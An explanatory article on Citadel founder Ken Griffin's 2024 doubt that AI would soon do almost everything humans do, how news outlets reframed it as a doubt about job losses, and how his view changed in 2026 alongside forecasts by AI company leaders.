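# Ken Griffin's 2024 doubt that AI would soon replace white-collar jobs

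## What Griffin said in June 2024 and how it was reported

Ken Griffin is an American investor and the founder and chief executive of the hedge fund Citadel. On June 28, 2024, he told the firm's summer interns in New York that he was not convinced by a forecast then in circulation that artificial intelligence (AI) would be doing almost everything humans do within three years. News outlets reported this as a doubt that AI would soon replace human jobs, a much bolder position than he took. Griffin changed his view in 2026, before the three years were up.

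Citadel is a hedge fund that invests money for large clients, including pension plans, university endowments, hospital systems and foundations. Griffin started it in 1990, a year after he graduated from Harvard. He is also founder and non-executive chairman of Citadel Securities, a separate company that dates from 2002, according to Citadel's profile of him. Citadel Securities is a market maker, which means it stands ready to buy and sell shares and other securities at prices it posts, and earns the small difference between the two prices. It handles about one in four US stock trades. Both businesses run on statistical models and fast software, and they recruit accordingly. Saacks (2024) reported for Business Insider that more than 85,000 people had applied for that summer's internships, which had a little over 300 places. Griffin was therefore speaking both as a heavy user of automation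 and as a recruiter with some reason to tell young people that their skills will keep their value.

### Where AI stood in mid-2024

The forecast was about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT. LLMs are a form of generative AI, which produces content such as text, code and images. They are also a form of machine learning, a broader category of methods that learn patterns from data.

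OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was still the standard of comparison when Griffin spoke. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), models in its class passed the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam, and fell a few percentage points short of passing the first level of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam.

They did far worse when left to carry out a task on their own. An AI system that works this way is called an agent, or described as "agentic". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards a goal, adapt as it works through many uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web.

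In April 2024, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested such agents on a real computer with 369 everyday tasks, including web browsing, email, spreadsheets and image editing. The agent received a picture or text description of the screen and used the mouse and keyboard, usually for no more than 15 steps. A script then checked the final state of the computer. The best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. On tasks involving several programs, the best agent completed 6.57%.

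METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, instead times skilled people on software tasks, then works out the task length at which a given AI succeeds half the time. METR (2026) put this "time horizon" at about three and a half minutes for two versions of GPT-4, and at five or six minutes for GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model in June 2024. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, examined 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 agent and found that in 12 it had kept repeating an action that had already failed.

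The gap has since narrowed a great deal. On *OS-Omni* (2026), a successor to the OSWorld test, three leading models beat the human score on Linux tasks, though the best model still trailed people by 33.5 points on iOS and 25.6 on macOS. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

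In 2024 some companies were already selling agents for office work. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* cites Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday, which all told investors that year about agents in live use. These statements show that the products had users, but give little idea of how much work the agents did. Specialists also disagreed about what would come next. In May 2024 a group of 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which recorded that some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The doubt Griffin expressed a month later was well within that range of expert opinion.

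### The remarks

The business channel CNBC reported the speech on Monday, July 1, and other outlets based their reports on its story. Benzinga's *Billionaire Investor Ken Griffin Contradicts Elon Musk* quotes Griffin at length. He said some people were convinced that "within three years almost everything we do as humans" would be done "in one form or another" by LLMs and other AI tools. He replied, "I am not convinced that these models will achieve that type of breakthrough". He limited this doubt to "the near future" and said he had a number of reasons for it.

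The forecast Griffin did not accept (the "three-year claim") is extremely strong. "Almost everything we do as humans" includes nursing, plumbing, cooking and raising children as well as office work. The claim would be false even if AI drafted every contract and wrote every line of code in the world by 2027. Griffin himself committed to little. Someone who is not convinced that a thing will happen may still give it a fair chance, and he gave no probability and no date more specific than "the near future." The three-year deadline came from the people he disagreed with. Counted from the day he spoke, it falls on June 28, 2027.

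He gave the example of self-driving cars, which have trouble in snow: "When the terrain changes, they have no idea what to do." Investors use the term "regime shift" for a change in underlying conditions after which patterns from past data no longer hold.

Griffin was enthusiastic about AI in the longer run. In Asia Business Daily's *Citadel Founder*, the English version of a South Korean report, he calls the moment a true inflection point for technology, says computing power has made it possible to tackle problems that nobody could solve five, ten or fifteen years earlier, and expects the end of cancer within our lifetime. His words seem to have been translated from English into Korean and back, so their general meaning is more reliable than the exact wording. Benzinga also reports the cancer prediction.

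The outlets disagree about which day Griffin spoke. In the Fortune story *Ken Griffin is hitting pause on the AI hype*, Hetzner (2024) says it was Monday, probably because CNBC published on a Monday. Asia Business Daily, working from the same CNBC report, puts the event in the week before, which fits Friday, June 28. Bloomberg Invest, a large investors' conference, also took place in New York that week, on June 25 and 26, but Griffin is not listed in the programme published by Bloomberg (2024).

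Citadel does not appear to have released a recording or transcript that would settle the exact wording. The closest source is Citadel Securities' *Ken Griffin on Building an Extraordinary Career* (2024), a short July 31 notice about a fireside chat with interns in New York, which the firm streamed live around the world. This may well be the same event. In the notice, Griffin talks about how quickly the firm gives its people responsibility, and Asia Business Daily reports him making much the same point at the June event. But the notice covers only his career advice and doesn't mention AI.

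### From "almost everything" to "jobs"

CNBC reported in its headline that Griffin was not convinced AI would "replace human jobs in the near future". Citadel Securities reposted it on its own media page, so the firm evidently had no serious objection to it. CNBC kept his qualification about timing but left out the scale of replacement he was discussing. "Replace human jobs" can mean replacing some jobs or nearly all of them, and only the second meaning is close to what he said.

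Fortune went further, with a headline on Hetzner's story that said Griffin was unconvinced that AI "will start replacing jobs in the next 3 years". The word "start" turns a doubt about near-total automation into a doubt that anyone would lose a job. He can hardly have meant that, since a year earlier Shin (2023), also in Fortune, had cited a count of nearly 4,000 technology workers who lost their jobs to AI in May 2023, and in the same story Griffin warned interns that programming would be "a big target for generative AI". In the body of the 2024 article, Hetzner wrote instead that Griffin disputed that tools like ChatGPT would become more valuable within three years than the top graduates he was hiring. That comparison with an elite few doesn't appear in the remarks as quoted.

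Benzinga's story set Griffin's remarks beside a separate prediction by Elon Musk, whom Griffin does not mention in the story. Musk had told a conference in Paris that AI could lead to massive job losses. The story gives no date by which he expected them, so his prediction does not conflict with Griffin's doubt about the near future. The headline also applies "no idea what to do" to LLMs, when Griffin had been talking about cars in the snow. Benzinga says its own text generator produced the story, with a human editor, which may explain some of this. Asia Business Daily made a smaller change with a large effect by putting "AI Will Not Replace Human Jobs in the Near Future" in quotation marks, as though Griffin had made a flat prediction.

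None of these outlets quotes Griffin using the word "white-collar" in 2024. That wording dates from June 2023, when, as Shin reported, he responded to talk of AI eliminating millions of white-collar jobs with "Not that fast". A month earlier, according to MIT News, he had predicted that LLMs would transform a substantial number of white-collar jobs.

An invented firm shows how far the headlines had moved from the quotation. Suppose it employs 100 analysts. Write *W* for the amount of work the firm wants done, measured in analysts' full-time years, and *a* for the share of that work that AI does. The number of analysts it needs is then

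*N* = *W* × (1 − *a*).

At the start *W* is 100 and *a* is zero, so *N* is 100. If AI takes over 40% of the work within three years and the firm wants no more analysis than before, *N* falls to 60. Forty people lose their jobs, though AI is still far from doing almost everything even in this one office. Griffin's doubt would be right and the Fortune headline badly wrong. If instead AI takes over half the work, and analysis becomes so cheap that the firm wants twice as much of it, *N* is 200 × 0.5, or 100, and nobody loses their job. The three-year claim is about *a*, which would have to come close to 1 across all human activity, while the headlines are about *N*.

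### Three questions

Much of the argument over AI and jobs comes from treating three questions as one: whether AI can do the work, whether employers hand the work over to it, and whether they then employ fewer people. The 2024 coverage touched on all three without separating them. Griffin's doubt about a "breakthrough" concerned what the models could do. The people he disagreed with had said that AI *would be doing* almost everything, which also requires employers and households to adopt it. The headlines were about employment.

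Tests such as OSWorld address only the first question. So do many estimates of occupational exposure, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, although some measure how much of it people already use AI for. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons* that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean an AI could automate all jobs. The human times come from people who, like new hires, have little background knowledge of the project. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no such score.

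Whether employers hand work to AI depends on cost, trust and habit as well as on what the models can do. Benzinga mentions research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that replacing employees with AI was often not yet worth the money. Hetzner recounts that Griffin liked to ask executives how their firms used AI, and got enthusiastic answers "that have almost nothing to do with AI". This is one investor's anecdote, but it conflicts with what software vendors were telling their shareholders that year.

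Employment is the hardest of the three to interpret. Task automation means that AI takes over part of someone's job, and job replacement means that the employer needs fewer people as a result. In the example above, the difference depended entirely on how much work the firm wanted. In real firms that amount also changes with interest rates, sales and the wider economy, so a fall in hiring after 2024 is not by itself evidence that AI caused it, and steady employment does not prove that AI took over no work.

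## Griffin's reasons, and why he changed his view in 2026

The press quoted only one of the reasons Griffin said he had for his doubt in 2024, which was that machine learning works poorly when conditions change. He gave two more on other occasions, arguing in June 2023 that LLMs made too many mistakes for finance and law, and in May 2024 that executives were crediting AI with gains from older technology. In spring 2026, he described AI agents at Citadel doing in hours what took highly trained researchers weeks, and he began to talk very differently about white-collar work.

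### Changing conditions

"Machine learning models do not do well in a world where regimes shift," Griffin said in the CNBC report, which NBC New York also carried. An invented example from the stock market shows why. A fund trains a model to predict an airline's share price from the price of oil. Throughout the training period oil gets dearer because wells are shutting down. The airline's fuel bill rises, and its shares fall by 0.5% for every 1% rise in oil. The model therefore learns that

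change in shares = −0.5 × change in oil.

Then the economy picks up. Oil prices now rise because factories and travellers are using more oil, the airline fills its planes, and its shares gain 0.3% for every 1% rise in oil. The next time oil goes up 2%, the model predicts that the shares will fall by 1%. The fund bets $10 million on the fall and expects to make $100,000. Instead the shares rise by 0.6% and it loses $60,000. More data from the first period would not have helped, because it would only have measured the old relationship more precisely. The effect on the shares depended on why oil was rising, and the model had no information about that.

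The problem gets worse the further ahead an investor looks. In MIT News' *Success at the intersection of technology and finance*, Griffin says that machine learning suits market making, where data is plentiful, but "starts to break down" over longer horizons. Simple arithmetic supports him. A US trading day contains 78 five-minute intervals and a year nearly 20,000, so a model that looks five minutes ahead soon has many examples to learn from. A model that looks a year ahead gets one new, non-overlapping example a year, and by the time it has thirty, the economy is no longer the one that produced the early examples. Citadel's remedy was to make each analyst state the economic theory behind an investment. An analyst who knows why airline shares fall when oil prices rise may be able to tell when that relationship will stop holding.

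Griffin was open to the technology. In a Stanford talk published by McDowell (2025), he recalled that his traders were using TensorFlow, Google's free machine learning software, ten days after its release. He also returned to self-driving cars and explained that snow changes the lines and contours a car has to recognise.

Self-driving cars are a poor example of his argument, and how they handle snow matters more for road safety than for office work. Snow comes back every winter, so a developer can test cars in it and train the next model on the results, but a market regime that has never occurred provides no data for training. A car also has to act within a second or so, while an AI that drafts contracts can stop at an unfamiliar clause and ask a lawyer.

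Unlike the oil model, LLMs learn from text about many past upheavals, and a user can give them today's news. An LLM that has just read that oil is rising because factories are busy can work out, without retraining, that airlines may do well. Griffin was unpersuaded at Stanford. He said these models rely on what has already happened, while investing means understanding what will happen next, and that over a year or two "they really start to fall apart". But human investors also have only the past to learn from, so the threat to their jobs depends on whether the models forecast worse than they do.

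Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare AI programs, or bots, with professional forecasters. Both give probabilities for coming events, and the head-to-head score is zero if they do equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of bots trailed the professionals by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, just after Griffin's speech to the interns. The gap had grown to 20.03 points by the second quarter of 2025, shortly before Stanford published his talk. It was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, when the ten best bots faced ten professionals. Two equally good teams would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

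Other evidence mostly supports this. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached the conclusion in its title. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. De Neufville (2026), who has been working with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his view of a year earlier that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. But Good Judgment, which works with superforecasters and so has the opposite interest, says in *Not So Fast* that it has not found LLMs to equal its forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

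Good Judgment also points out that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, which limits how well the results test Griffin's claim. The questions in the spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026, so none looked much beyond four months ahead, while he was talking about one or two years. The results do weaken his reasoning, since the outcome of next month's election is as absent from the training text as the outcome of next year's. But they don't show whether the models fall behind people at longer range. Matching good forecasters also wouldn't be enough for a hedge fund, which makes money only when it knows better than the market. Still, Griffin told the Stanford students that his best stock pickers are right about 54% of the time, so the human standard is lower than it sounds.

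### Mistakes

In June 2023 Griffin had a simpler objection, about accuracy. He told that year's interns that some professions can live with errors, but "you have to be really accurate in finance", and in law too. Shin (2023), in *Ken Griffin thinks ‘the A.I. community is making a terrible mistake’*, suggests Griffin had in mind a lawyer who had recently filed a brief written with AI that cited nonexistent cases. He was much bleaker with programmers, telling them that the days of being simply "a good programmer" were numbered and that they should get close to the business problems their code was meant to solve.

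The objection is strongest where a mistake does serious damage and is hard to spot. If a task takes an analyst ten hours and checking an AI's version takes two, the AI saves eight. If the only way to find the mistakes is to redo the whole task, the AI saves no time, even if most of its answers are good. The time it takes to check the work therefore matters at least as much as the error rate, and it varies a great deal within a profession. The lawyer could have looked up the cases before filing, but nobody can check a two-year forecast of a company's profits until the two years are up.

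This may be why Griffin had seemed to say the opposite only two months earlier, at MIT in April 2023, when he said ChatGPT would write a lease better than a young lawyer. A more senior lawyer would normally read a young lawyer's lease anyway, and can read ChatGPT's in the same way. Ease of checking would also be a reason to expect AI to take over programming first, since a programmer can run code and see whether it works. Griffin did not give that reason in the remarks Shin quotes. He divided the risk by profession, and so missed that many tasks in finance have answers that are just as easy to check.

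### Gains from other technology

Griffin made his remark that executives' AI stories had "almost nothing to do with AI" at the Milken Institute's conference in May 2024, a large annual gathering of investors and executives. Hetzner reports that he thought AI's effect on business was still small. He did see an indirect effect, with excitement about AI getting older projects funded. In a CNBC interview at the conference, transcribed in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Ken Griffin* (2024), he said AI had turned the minds of corporate America back "towards using technology again", and that executives were now raising productivity with machine learning and digitalisation.

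He has since made the same point with a longer story. In the May 2026 transcript of the Milken Institute's *Conversation with Citadel’s Ken Griffin*, he recalls asking seven or eight chief executives of very large companies how AI was transforming their businesses. They told him six or seven extraordinary stories, "none of which involved AI". A month later, in Goldman Sachs' *Citadel's Ken Griffin on AI, US-China Tensions, and US Data Centers* (2026), he said the conversation took place at a dinner about two years earlier and counted four or five stories, again none involving AI. He was plainly counting from memory, but his point was the same both times.

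In the Fortune article *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage’*, Lichtenberg (2026) mentions the six or seven extraordinary stories but leaves out that none involved AI. Because the article is about Griffin's change of view, the omission makes the stories look like part of the reason for it. In a July Fortune article, *Ken Griffin says everyone is misinterpreting the AI revolution*, Lichtenberg (2026) included the omitted fact and called it a new twist, although Griffin had said it at Milken in May.

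How many of the executives were wrong depends on what counts as AI. Griffin told Goldman Sachs that the executives' gains came from machine learning, optimisation, digitisation and technology generally. Machine learning is usually defined as a branch of AI, so an executive who called it AI was right, but moving paper records onto computers is not AI. Griffin's distinction is still useful for judging the three-year claim, which was about LLMs and related tools, because a better delivery schedule is no evidence that an LLM can do an analyst's job. However, the dinner took place in about mid-2024, when AI agents failed at most everyday computer tasks. It is weak evidence of what companies were doing with AI by the time he told the story, and no evidence of what the models would be able to do by 2027.

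### What he said in 2025

Before 2026, Griffin was less sceptical of AI than the word "garbage", which he used of it at Davos in January 2026, suggests. He told the Stanford students that call centres as we know them would be extinct in five to ten years. He also said that a friend's multinational had roughly 8,000 people in documentation and expected to need about 1,000 within three years. These were "really good high-paying white-collar jobs", he said, and people who had spent a career on such specialised work would find it painful to look for something else. So he already thought it plausible that an employer would cut most of a white-collar department that quickly.

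He made an exception for his own industry. He said at Stanford that generative AI had saved Citadel some time, but that he could not call it game-changing. Bloomberg's *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets* (2025) reports, based on accounts from people at a closed investors' conference, that he said in October 2025 that "for uncovering alpha it just falls short". Alpha is the return an investor earns above that of the market as a whole.

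The same month, he came as close as he ever had to putting a date on his doubt. Asked about AI share prices in an interview published by Citadel Securities, he said there was "a real chance" that what AI's leaders were promising would take 20 or 30 years instead of three to five. He compared it with the personal computer, whose effects are still unfolding after 50 years. The comparison is reasonable for the economy as a whole, since companies have to reorganise before they get much out of a new machine. It is a weaker guide to how soon the machine will be able to do a particular job, which is what surprised him seven months later.

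### The system that reproduced research papers

In May 2026 Griffin told another Stanford audience that AI at Citadel had become "profoundly more powerful" within months. He said AI agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs weeks or months. The Deep Dive's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin Recasts AI Risk Inside High Finance* quotes him as saying that these extraordinarily skilled jobs were being "automated by agentic AI", and he chose the word "automated" with some care. He said he had gone home one Friday "fairly depressed" at what this would do to society.

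At Goldman Sachs on June 2, he described the system behind that Friday. Citadel's researchers read academic finance papers to find patterns they might trade on, such as shares doing well after a company buys some back. They reproduce a paper's results, then test the pattern "out of sample", on data not used in the paper, because a pattern can fit one set of years by luck and vanish in the next. This took a young researcher six to eight weeks per paper. A colleague of Griffin's built an agentic system that takes two to three hours on average to read a paper, reproduce it, check the published results and run the out-of-sample test.

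If the researcher works 40 hours a week on nothing else, six to eight weeks is 240 to 320 hours, and the system is 80 to 160 times as fast. Griffin did not say how often it gets a paper wrong or how much time people spend checking its work, so the saving in labour may be much smaller. It would still be very large if checking took a week.

Griffin also put the gain in software engineering at only 15% to 25%, as Lichtenberg reported in May. In 2023 he had expected programming to be hit first and finance to be protected by its need for accuracy, so this looks like the reverse of his forecast. But the two figures measure different things. The 15% to 25% seems to describe software work as a whole, and the paper system does one task. If a task takes up a share *f* of someone's working time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the person's overall output rises by a factor of

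1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

For a researcher who spends a fifth of the week reproducing papers, *f* is 0.2. With *s* at 80, the result is about 1.25, a gain of 25%, which is the top of the range Griffin gave for software. For someone who does nothing else, *f* is 1 and the gain is eightyfold. Griffin spoke of "a legion" of young people doing this work, so some of them may do little else. These figures do not prove that his ranking of the professions was wrong, though it probably was.

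### What the change refutes

The paper system does little to weaken Griffin's argument about changing conditions. A published paper sets out its method and results, so the system has instructions to follow and an answer to check its own against, which makes mistakes unusually easy to find. The out-of-sample test is just as well defined, since it applies the same method to different data. It can also detect a regime shift, because a pattern that held in one period but not the next will fail the test. But it does not show whether a pattern that has held so far will hold next year, which is the question Griffin had said the models could not answer.

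The system does refute an assumption that Griffin never stated but seems to have held, that work requiring a PhD consists mostly of that kind of judgement. Much of that work turned out to be long, difficult and well specified. He came close to admitting this at Goldman Sachs, when he said AI was now solving problems that most people would have thought "beyond the reach of AI just two or three years ago". Two years earlier, he had told the interns he was not convinced such a breakthrough was near.

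He has also changed what he means by AI. In 2024 he inferred the limits of LLMs from the faults of machine learning in general, and in 2025 he called generative AI "another branch" of machine learning. In 2026 he distinguished the two and, as Lichtenberg explains in the July article, reserved "AI" for something closer to agentic systems. At Goldman Sachs he listed self-driving cars under machine learning. If they belong there, their trouble with snow was never evidence about AI in his new sense. His argument from cars to LLMs depends on the broad meaning, but he used the narrow one when he told the chief executives that their gains did not come from AI. It would be better to drop the argument from definitions. LLMs are machine learning models, and whether they share a particular weakness of older ones can be tested, as Metaculus has done for forecasting.

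Griffin said at Goldman Sachs that Citadel had dismissed nobody because of the system. The firm has far more problems than people to work on them, so it uses the time saved to do more research. This matches the earlier example of a firm that wants more work done as the work gets cheaper. It is believable for a hedge fund, where a few good ideas "could be worth quite a bit of money", but few employers are in that position. A manufacturer has only so many manuals to translate. Griffin seems to see this, since at Stanford in 2025 and at Milken and Goldman Sachs in 2026 he described translators' work as disappearing or already gone. A count of dismissals also leaves out jobs that are never created. At Goldman Sachs he described a start-up that would normally need 30 or 40 people but was running on a few, with agents doing the rest of the work.

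By October 20, 2026, Griffin was saying that AI was already threatening white-collar jobs. "You're seeing the threat to white collar jobs playing out," he told Bloomberg in an interview at a New York conference, quoted in TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). He did not think most companies were using AI well, and called corporate America "very uneven" at getting value from it. 赵's *对冲基金界乔丹*, a fuller account of the interview, written in Chinese, adds that he again expected translators to lose their work and complained that people talked about retraining but did nothing.

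He still made an exception for Citadel. According to 赵's account, the firm had given every equity researcher an AI assistant at the end of 2025, but Griffin warned against handing human judgement over to AI and said Citadel's advantage lay in its people's creativity, originality and analysis. He may be right, and the forecasting results do not show otherwise. But he also recruits those people and asks investors to pay for their work, and he had been just as confident about finance in October 2025, a few months before the Friday that depressed him.

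## The faster forecasts from AI company leaders

In the remarks the press quoted, Griffin did not name the people who expected AI to be doing almost everything within three years. Elon Musk and two people with ties to OpenAI had made bold forecasts in the weeks before he spoke, and the heads of AI companies have since made others about office work. Each of these forecasts was for less change or a later date than the one he rejected.

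### Forecasts from May and June 2024

Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, told the VivaTech conference in Paris by video link in May 2024 that "in a benign scenario probably none of us will have a job" (Fortune, 2024). He seems to have given no date for this. KSL's *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs* (2024) reports that he thought AI and robots would supply whatever people wanted, and that anyone who still wished to work could do so as a hobby. According to DailyAI's *Elon Musk says “Probably none of us will have a job”* (2024), he put the odds of a benign outcome, in which AI does not destroy humanity, at 80%.

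At Dartmouth College on June 8, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and said she expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* quotes her more exact estimate, "A year and a half, let's say", which means about December 2025. She thought AI would affect all cognitive work. But Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, reported for the college's engineering school that she said she couldn't predict exactly which jobs would disappear, change or emerge.

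A columnist in the student newspaper The Dartmouth (2024) objected that "PhD-level" apparently meant only a better score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions. That was a fair complaint in 2024, because answering exam questions is not research. It became harder to maintain in May 2026, five months after the date Murati had forecast, when Griffin described agents at Citadel doing the work of people with PhDs. His example was one kind of work at one firm, but Murati's forecast covered only specific tasks.

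Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness* in the same month. He expected AI to be able to work as a remote employee by about 2027. A company would give the AI a project, as it might a new hire, and the AI would use the same messages, documents and software as everyone else.

### Forecasts about office work

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and that unemployment could rise to between 10% and 20%. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) repeats the unemployment range.

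The two parts of his forecast are consistent only at the lower end of that range. About 4 in every 100 US workers are unemployed. For unemployment to reach 10%, another 6 would have to lose their jobs and find no others. If those 6 were half of the entry-level office staff, there would be 12 such workers in every 100, which is believable. For unemployment to reach 20%, another 16 would have to lose their jobs. That would require 32 entry-level office workers in every 100, so the higher figure makes sense only if many other people lose their jobs too.

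Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than his view. In May 2026 he argued that even if AI automates 90% of a workflow, the remaining 10% creates new demand for people, who each get far more done (Tencent Technology, July 2026). In the invented firm of 100 analysts, that keeps everyone employed only if the firm wants ten times as much analysis. In an essay the next month, he wrote that large and lasting job losses were still quite likely, and might be inherent in a technology that reproduces so much of human thinking (凤凰网). *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning about entry-level jobs again in November. If he meant five years from then, he has moved his latest date from May 2030 to late 2031, but both articles may have been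 repeating the old forecast.

Anthropic as a company is less definite. In September it published three scenarios for the US job market, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its figure, a loss over four years, from them. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had written that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented this as a refutation of Amodei. But according to *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (中财网, 2026), McCrory expected AI not to raise overall unemployment noticeably for at least another year. That period includes Griffin's deadline of June 2027, but Amodei's forecast runs for three more years.

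Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave a much earlier date. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He said of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" in 12 to 18 months, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Fortune (2026) took this to mean that law and business graduates had 18 months before they were "out of luck". In June he objected, "I said 'tasks'", according to CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. He had, but a lawyer whose tasks are mostly automated keeps a full-time job only if there is much more legal work to do.

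On December 7 Suleyman gave a new forecast that AI would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks, "likely in '27, but certainly by '28". *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this forecast as "slightly roomier". It also covered only what AI would be able to do, whereas in February he had said that AI would be doing the work too.

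Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has retreated furthest from these forecasts. In May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone by then, and no longer foresaw a "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He had let an AI answer his messages, found how much people care about dealing with a person, and gone back to answering some himself. That is a good reason to think chief executives will keep writing to their colleagues themselves, but a much weaker reason to think jobs such as reconciling invoices are safe. In October he encouraged young people starting work to "go do the new thing", a remark quoted in Moore's *I think this is a great time*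 (2026).

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Hedge | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, May 2024 | "probably none of us will have a job" | None | Only "in a benign scenario" | Jobs |
| Murati, June 2024 | "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" | About December 2025 | "let's say" | Ability |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI able to work as a remote employee | About 2027 | Plausible, not certain | Ability |
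| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | "could" | Jobs |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most tasks in computer-based office work "fully automated" | February to August 2027 | "most"; tasks, not jobs | Ability and use |
| Altman, May 2026 | No "jobs apocalypse" | None | The risk may still prove real | Jobs |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Large and lasting job losses | None | Quite likely, not certain | Jobs |
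| Suleyman, December 2026 | AI better than people at "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks | "likely" 2027, "certainly" by 2028 | "many, if not most" | Ability |

Griffin's 2024 doubt does not strictly contradict any of these forecasts. Suleyman's February forecast comes closest, because its 18-month period ends only weeks after Griffin's three-year period. But both men would be right if, for example, computer work made up 40% of all paid work and AI took over 80% of it. AI would then do 32% of paid work, and people would still do the rest, along with all unpaid cooking and child-rearing.

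Griffin's reasons are harder to reconcile with the forecasts. He doubted that the models would achieve a breakthrough because they do badly when conditions change. An AI with that weakness could hardly work as the remote employee Aschenbrenner describes, or do most of an accountant's work unaided. Griffin therefore disagrees with Aschenbrenner and Suleyman about what the models can do.

### Why they expect change so soon

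The forecasters start from how fast AI has been improving. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind the leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together, these multiply to about a tenfold gain each year and a 10,000-fold gain in four. He judged that models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years before GPT-4, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

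Suleyman explains why such growth surprises people. He says researchers spent 2010 to 2020 in "the flat part of the exponential", when capability kept rising tenfold with little effect on the world. For example, a system that can do one office task in 10,000 could do one in 100 after two tenfold gains, and few people outside the field would have reason to care. After two more, it could do them all. The weak point in this reasoning is that ten times the computing power does not mean ten times as many tasks, and the last tasks may be by far the hardest.

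A second argument for the faster forecasts is that agents can take on whole projects. If AI can do each step of a project but a person has to check and connect the steps, the employer still needs the person. Small gains in reliability can change that quickly. A system that never corrects itself and gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step project without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time.

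Software also spreads faster than machinery. A manufacturer has to build, deliver and install every robot, while an AI company can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day. Suleyman describes writing, coding and making images as already "almost zero marginal cost". An AI that works like a remote employee would need even less preparation, because it could use a company's existing programs.

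But a company can install software in a day and take years to reorganise around it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nothing an AI company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically. In her Straits Times column *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026), Sarah O'Connor calls Suleyman's February forecast "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful". She thinks predictions like his show how little people appreciate what others' jobs involve. Her objection is stronger against his claim that AI would be doing the work than against his claim that AI would be able to do it.

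### Griffin at Davos and the question of motives

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Griffin dismissed the forecast that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within five years as "hype pushed to justify data center spend", Fortune (2026) reported. He thought US spending on data centres, which house the computers that run AI, could reach $500 billion that year. He said nobody could raise that much without promising to "profoundly change the world", according to IBTimes UK's *Citadel's Ken Griffin Says AI Boom is Fueled by Hype*.

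The forecasters reply that they are warning people. Altman said in Sydney that he had spoken up because he saw "a real risk". Amodei denies wanting to be a prophet of doom and says he wanted policymakers to be better prepared. His June essay supports him, because it proposes measures that would be unlikely to attract investors. If demand for human labour falls permanently, he wrote, governments should tax the companies concerned and raise capital gains taxes to pay for a basic income.

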